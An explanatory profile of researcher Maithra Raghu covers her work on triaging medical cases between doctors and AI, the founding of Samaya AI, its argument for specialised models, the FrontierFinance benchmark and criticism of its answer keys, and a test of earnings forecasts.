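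The margin was smaller on the retinal images, where direct prediction scored 78.1% and the best classifier 76.6%. Raghu and colleagues also tested the models on a separate set of images with more reliable reference grades. Typically more than ten doctors, most of them specialists, had graded each image individually, and three doctors had agreed on a final grade after discussion. The models had to identify images whose individual grades differed from that consensus. Every direct model beat every classifier in all five versions of the task. In the version that compared the majority grade with the consensus, the best direct model scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%.

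They also ranked the images from most to least contentious. On average, the direct models' rankings were about as accurate as rankings based on five doctors' grades per image, and the classifiers' rankings were about as accurate as those based on four. Hospitals may find it more useful that either method can identify difficult cases before any doctor has looked at them.

### Dividing the cases

Knowing which cases are hard makes it possible to decide who should handle each one. Comparisons of doctors with AI usually ask which has the lower average error, as if a hospital had to give all its cases to one or the other. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu and colleagues instead looked for the division of cases that minimizes

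Σ g(x) over the machine's cases + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the doctors' cases, with Σ kₓ ≤ B

Here g(x) is the machine's expected error on case x, f(x, kₓ) is the doctors' expected error after kₓ units of effort, and B is the total effort available. A unit could be one doctor's reading of the image. If every case that goes to doctors gets equal effort, the solution is to rank the cases by f − g and give the machine those with the highest values.

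Consider three cases and one doctor who has time for only one of them:

| Case | Machine's chance of error (g) | Doctor's chance of error (f) | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4% | +3 points |
| B | 20% | 5% | −15 points |
| C | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

If the machine reads all three cases, the expected number of errors is 0.61. The doctor should read case B, which lowers the total to 0.46. Sending the doctor case C, where the machine is least reliable, would lower it only to 0.56, because that case is hard for the doctor too. If the doctor had time for a second case, adding C would lower the total to 0.41. Having the doctor read all three would raise it to 0.44, since the machine is better than the doctor at A.

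On the retinal images, the doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%. Optimal triage, with the freed effort going to extra readings of the remaining images, lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. Doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, but identifying those images was still useful. Two small networks that predicted the doctors' and the algorithm's errors divided the cases better than the algorithm's own uncertainty did, as expected from case C. A ranking based on the true errors did much better still. Hospitals could not use it, because it requires knowing the correct diagnoses in advance, but it indicates how much better predictions of error could improve the results.

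The two predictors also picked out 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no mistakes. Raghu and her co-authors argued that a hospital could automate such cases even if it considered a machine's error much worse than a doctor's. The argument depends on the error rate staying at or near zero for new patients, and the carefully graded test set was small.

The study simulated the division by sampling grades that doctors had already given, so it does not show what would happen in a working clinic. Doctors who see the machine's answer may change their own, for better or worse. Raghu later worked on a project on this question, according to a Thermal Speakers biography. Doctors and an AI system first assessed cases separately, and the doctors then saw the cases again with the AI tool. The framework also uses the time it saves for harder images, whereas the benefit Raghu described to STAT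 was more time with patients, so a hospital would have to choose how to divide the saved time between the two.

### The thesis and recognition

Raghu finished her doctorate in September 2020 with the thesis *Insights on Deep Representations for Machine Learning Systems and Human Collaborations*. The title covers both her work on what networks learn and her work on how people can use them. In a talk that year, *Insight-Driven Machine Learning Design with Human Expert Collaborations*, she gave a reason for combining the two. She said that designing networks was laborious and opaque, and that the resulting failures made it harder for the systems to work with human experts.

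In the research on second opinions, the best predictors of disagreement between doctors were small networks that took a late-layer representation from the diagnostic network as input. They did better than a full-sized network trained end to end on the images, which had too few images with several grades to learn from. The representation learned for diagnosis thus also carried information about which images doctors would disagree on.

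Raghu also wrote a guide with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and later an investor in her company. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Raghu and Schmidt, 2020) aims to help scientists in other fields who have growing amounts of data but do not know which methods to try first. It covers networks for images, sequences and graphs, along with ways to train them on little data and interpret the results.

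MIT selected Raghu for its Rising Stars programme in electrical engineering and computer science in 2018. In her abstract for the programme, she described analysing representations as a way to help estimate uncertainty from noisy healthcare data. By September 2019 she was on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list in science, according to her biography for an O'Reilly conference. In 2020 STAT named her one of its Wunderkinds, an award for early-career researchers in health and medicine in North America. On her website, she attributes the award to her work on human-AI collaboration in healthcare.

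## Samaya AI and the case for specialised systems (2022–2026)

Raghu left Google Brain in 2022 and founded Samaya AI with Fabio Petroni, a researcher at Meta AI. Samaya's agents do research for investors and bankers. The founders thought large language models would be useful in finance, but doubted that one model built for every task would be reliable enough. "Expert intelligence emerges from specialization," Raghu told Fortune (Kahn, 2025, *Samaya AI, startup building AI for financial services, raises $43.5 million*). According to Samaya AI's *Our vision*, investors who follow a single sector miss what is coming from neighbouring ones, while those who follow the whole economy miss the details that decide an investment.

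New Enterprise Associates, a venture capital firm, led the $43.5 million funding round of May 2025. Other investors included Eric Schmidt; Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; and David Siegel, a co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma. The venture arms of NVIDIA and Databricks invested in February 2026. Morgan Stanley's Institutional Securities Group and several hedge funds were using the product in 2025. Samaya AI now reports more than 10,000 seats, or licences, at large banks, but this figure does not show how many people use the product.

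### The 2023 essay

Raghu set out the reasoning behind the company in *Does one large model rule them all?*, a 2023 essay with Schmidt and Matei Zaharia, a co-founder of Databricks. They asked whether fewer than five organizations, each with one general model, would end up powering every important AI product, and expected that this would not happen. All three had, or later acquired, a direct or indirect stake in Samaya.

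They imagined ranking every task AI could do by value. At the top are a few tasks with large markets, such as coding assistance and search. Below them is a long tail of small, loosely defined jobs, such as sorting customer-support requests. They predicted that specialised systems would prevail in the high-value tasks and general models in the long tail.

The argument is that when work is valuable, every improvement in quality is worth making, so developers keep fixing whatever the system gets wrong. The remaining mistakes and their fixes are specific to the job, so the system becomes more specialised as it gets better.

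Their example is self-driving cars. Suppose a future general model, "GPT-(4+n)", turns out to be good at driving. A carmaker can't replace its whole system at once, so it adds the new model as one component. Tests then reveal gaps, and engineers close them with solutions made for driving. In the end they may surround the general model with specialised parts or remove it.

This assumes that the specialised part stays ahead. The next general model may close the same gap before the carmaker has recovered the money it spent on specialising. Whether specialisation is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast general models improve compared with how long specialising takes, and the essay has no estimate of either.

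The argument also depends on access to models and data. Developers learn a lot from users' corrections, but acting on them may require retraining a model or rearranging the whole system, which is expensive and often impossible with someone else's general model. Companies with valuable private data or trade secrets, such as a chipmaker or a hedge fund, are also unlikely to give them to an outside AI lab for training. Raghu and her co-authors expected such companies to build their own systems or choose a specialised partner.

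Finally, they expected cheaper copies to catch up with most general models, because researchers publish their methods and computing gets cheaper. But if the cost of a leading model rises tenfold and its usefulness rises in proportion, few organizations can afford to copy it, and a small number of expensive general models will persist. If costs stay level, or rise without a matching gain in usefulness, general models become a commodity.

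The prediction is hard to refute because a specialised system, as they define it, can contain a general model. A bank that connects Claude to a database of company filings has arguably built such a system. A stricter test is whether a company like Samaya can build a system that beats a general model with good tools.

The title of a later post on Samaya's blog, *The best AIs will be constructed, not emergent*, sums up the same position. The post dates from about autumn 2024 and has no listed author, so it is safer to treat it as the company's view than as Raghu's. It opens by describing a change already under way, with model building consolidating and activity moving to applications, whereas the 2023 essay made a forecast.

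### How the product follows the argument

Samaya's first product, a research tool, divided each task among many smaller language models, some of which checked the others' output. Raghu called this a "lattice of experts" and told Kahn that it greatly reduced the chance of hallucination, in which a model invents information. In the press release on the funding round, however, Samaya AI quoted her as promising "expert level quality and no hallucinations". Her claim to Kahn is more believable, since a checking model can also make mistakes.

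The same press release introduced Causal World Models, an agent that builds a graph of causes and effects and uses it to reason about a question. Samaya tried it on the Trump administration's proposed tariffs, and it drew a diagram of how they would affect different parts of the economy. Kahn describes this demonstration but does not compare the diagram with the tariffs' later effects. In February 2026 Samaya added the Agent Control Plane, which it presents as a new architecture for its agents.

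Samaya's work on interpreting questions is a more concrete case for specialisation. If a user asked how Costco's most recent quarter compares with the previous one, an analyst would compare the last two quarters that Costco has reported. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from Google, instead compared the latest reported quarter with the current one, which had no results yet. Samaya argues that openly available models often have the necessary knowledge but lack the financial judgement to apply it, so it trains them further (post-training) on finance questions.

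Raghu's pitch is that a team of agents can "1000x the output of a single analyst". She presents this technology as a way for analysts to do more, much as she had hoped that networks would give doctors more time. A bank that gets far more work from each analyst could also employ fewer of them.

### FrontierFinance

In July 2026 Samaya published FrontierFinance, a benchmark of investment research, along with its own results. It claimed in the headline of its press release that its system had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Samaya AI, 2026). In April, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had published an unrelated test of long financial tasks done on a computer, also called *FrontierFinance*.

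Samaya's benchmark has 220 questions. An easy one asks how many people US Steel employs. One of the hardest asks for a screen of large biotech companies with recent trial results, a ranking by how much analysts disagree about them, and then an analysis of the top company's share-price volatility. Former analysts and bankers wrote the questions and an answer key for each, 11,543 criteria in all. Three language models vote on whether an answer meets each criterion. The overall score is

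score = average over all questions of (criteria met / criteria in the key)

If a system meets 6 of 8 criteria on one question and 11 of 44 on another, it scores 75% and 25%, for an average of 50%. Pooling the criteria would give 33%, because the question with more criteria would count for more.

In the August 2026 technical paper *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues tested general models with two sets of tools. One was plain web search, and the other was an open-source package of six tools, including a search of US company filings, market prices and a calculator. Samaya's system used the company's own models, data index and search engines. All the systems used only public information.

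| System | Tools | Score | Model cost per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaya, high effort | Samaya's own | 56.0% | $1.81 | 278 s |
| Samaya, default | Samaya's own | 52.9% | $0.93 | 218 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finance package | 49.2% | $4.06 | 165 s |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Finance package | 46.8% | $3.03 | 171 s |
| Kimi K3 | Finance package | 46.4% | $0.90 | 336 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Finance package | 45.0% | $2.61 | 156 s |
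| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web search | 33.0% | $1.47 | 54 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Finance package | 43.5% | $2.80 | 233 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Web search | 20.7% | $0.55 | 192 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance package | 30.5% | $1.72 | 222 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Web search | 30.7% | – | 91 s |

Samaya AI's July launch post, *Introducing FrontierFinance*, gave Samaya a single score of 50.8% at about a quarter of Fable 5's cost. The August paper reports two settings. The default setting has a similar cost advantage, so it is probably the one to compare with the July score, which would make the improvement about two points. Most of the apparent jump to 56.0% comes from the higher-effort setting, which costs twice as much.

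Zhang and colleagues concluded that the tools around a model matter more than the model itself, but their table supports a weaker claim. The finance package more than doubled GPT 5.5's score but did not raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and scores still ranged from 30.5% to 49.2% among the models tested with that package. Zhang and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Samaya's tools, or Samaya's models with the open package, so Samaya's 6.8-point lead could come from its tools, its specially trained models or both.

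The cost comparison is also incomplete because it includes the cost of running the main language model but not data, storage and other services. Samaya relies heavily on an index that it has to build and maintain. Even so, the default system scored 6.5 points more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), for nearly the same model cost.

On these questions, Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5, the most expensive general model, for less than a quarter of the cost. This result fits the essay's forecast about cheap copies.

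Samaya also had an advantage because its own experts had written the questions. The 220 used came from a pool of more than 4,500, and the company kept the rest for internal development, so its engineers could practise on thousands of similar questions with answer keys in the same style. Even so, the system met only 37% of the essential criteria on the hardest third of the questions, and 80% on the easiest third. These figures do not measure hallucination, because a missed criterion may be an omission rather than an invented fact.

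### Faults in the answer keys

A former hedge-fund analyst who builds a competing system read all 220 questions and their keys. The Agentic Analyst reported faults in 163 keys (74%) in *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, and judged 75 of those keys bad enough to fail a correct answer. One question asks for the volume of beer that Molson Coors sold, but nearly all the essential criteria concern its net sales in dollars. Two almost identical questions about the payments company Marqeta have keys with 8 and 44 criteria, and the same system scored twelve points higher on one than on the other.

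To check for bias, The Agentic Analyst mixed 73 of the suspect keys with 20 that had seemed sound and had two models judge them without labels. GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both found problems in 67 of the 73 and in only 5 of the 20. But GPT rated 54 of the suspect keys bad enough to fail a correct answer, while Claude rated only 29 that badly. The evidence that many keys have faults is therefore strong, but the number that would fail a correct answer is uncertain. Samaya does not appear to have replied publicly.

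Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that two analysts can give different but equally valid answers to some questions, but argued that these differences average out over many criteria. Averaging removes errors only if they are independent, and many of these are not. In a question about Norwegian Cruise Line, 191 of the 199 criteria reproduce one analyst's debt model, so a system that makes other reasonable assumptions fails nearly all of them at once. Every system loses points to faulty answer keys, but Samaya's may lose fewer if it learned the same experts' habits in training.

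The Agentic Analyst also found that every system did worse in the categories with more faulty answer keys. This does not prove that the faults lowered the scores, because open-ended questions are harder both to answer and to write a fair key for.

The leaderboard shows one run per system and no margins of error, so some gaps could also be due to chance. Suppose the gap between two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points. The average gap over 220 questions then has a standard error of 30/√220, or about 2 points. Samaya's July lead of 1.6 points over Fable 5 would be well within chance, but its August lead of 6.8 points would not. The actual standard deviation is unpublished, and this calculation does not account for errors in the keys.

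The last objection is that many questions ask for an answer as of a day in 2024 or 2025, yet the general models could search the web of 2026. Samaya's system applied a cut-off date to its own index. According to The Agentic Analyst, the open package told the general models to answer as if it were March 1, 2026, whereas Zhang and colleagues write that they gave every system the question's own date. Hindsight would help the general models, but a wrong date would hurt them on any question about the "latest quarter", so it is unclear which systems this favoured.

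### Newer models and outside evidence

Samaya AI's lead in quality over general models lasted only a few months. On its current homepage, the company reports that its "Legacy" system matched Claude Fable 5.1 in FrontierFinance results from before October 2026, at 74% lower model cost. Samaya has since introduced Sterling, a post-trained model for financial research that it describes as state of the art.

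General models have also advanced on other finance tests. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first on the Finance Agent v2 benchmark in late October 2026, with 65.4%. That score is not comparable with those above. Finance Agent v2 supplied the open package of tools, but its questions are different. According to Samaya's own analysis, they are almost never as hard as the hardest third of FrontierFinance.

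The best support for the essay's premise about private data comes from outside Samaya, in a model that the hedge fund Bridgewater and the AI startup Thinking Machines trained on documents labelled by Bridgewater's experts. One of the six tasks in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* was to decide whether a central-bank document signals where interest rates are heading. The tuned model averaged 84.7% accuracy against 78.2% for the best general model, at 13.8 times lower cost, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT*. That is about 30% fewer errors. Accuracy here means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors, which favours a model trained on their labels but is also what a fund needs if it wants its own judgement applied to thousands of documents.

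General AI companies are moving into Samaya's market. In September 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects GPT-6 Astra to data from firms such as PitchBook and Crunchbase, as Lucy (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*. Samaya also works with PitchBook and Crunchbase, so access to their data no longer sets it apart. Samaya lets customers run some of its functions inside Claude or ChatGPT, which means a general assistant can call on the specialised system. This reverses the arrangement in the self-driving example, where the specialised system used the general model as a component.

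### Predicting earnings

FrontierFinance leaves out forecasts, but Samaya has begun to make them. In October 2026 it told Fortune that it could predict companies' quarterly results better than Wall Street analysts, and the magazine set up a test. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) compared Samaya's forecasts with the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts, for 50 large companies that reported between October 26 and November 5. Samaya submitted a figure for revenue or earnings per share at least a day before each announcement.

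Samaya came closer than analysts for 40 of the 50 companies. It forecast revenue of $2.30 billion for the software company Palantir, where analysts expected $2.18 billion and the actual figure was $2.31 billion. Its worst miss was for Yum Brands, where it forecast earnings of $1.42 a share, analysts expected $1.49 and the actual figure was $1.56.

If each comparison were a coin toss, 40 or more wins would happen about once in 84,000 tries, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the comparisons are not independent, because one economic surprise can affect many companies in the same quarter. Companies also beat the consensus more often than they miss it, so a forecaster could win many of the comparisons by adding a little to each consensus figure. A test over several quarters, with that simple rule as a baseline, would be more convincing. This test did at least avoid using past results,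 which a model may have seen in training.

The test did not include a general model either, so it provides little evidence about specialisation. Samaya itself credited the leading models in general in the title of one post, *Frontier AI models outperform human experts on earnings prediction for the first time*. Other researchers found weaker performance. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), the strongest models, working from company filings, beat the median individual analyst in only 40–43% of cases.

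Raghu told Roberts that analysts tended to win on very large companies, about which banks write extensive private research. Samaya had trained its model mostly on public filings, news and interviews. She said the company would probably add analysts' notes, but worried that they would teach the model to stay close to the consensus. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* gives some support to this concern. When the researchers gave models the consensus as a starting point, the forecasts moved closer to the analysts' and further from the earnings companies later reported.
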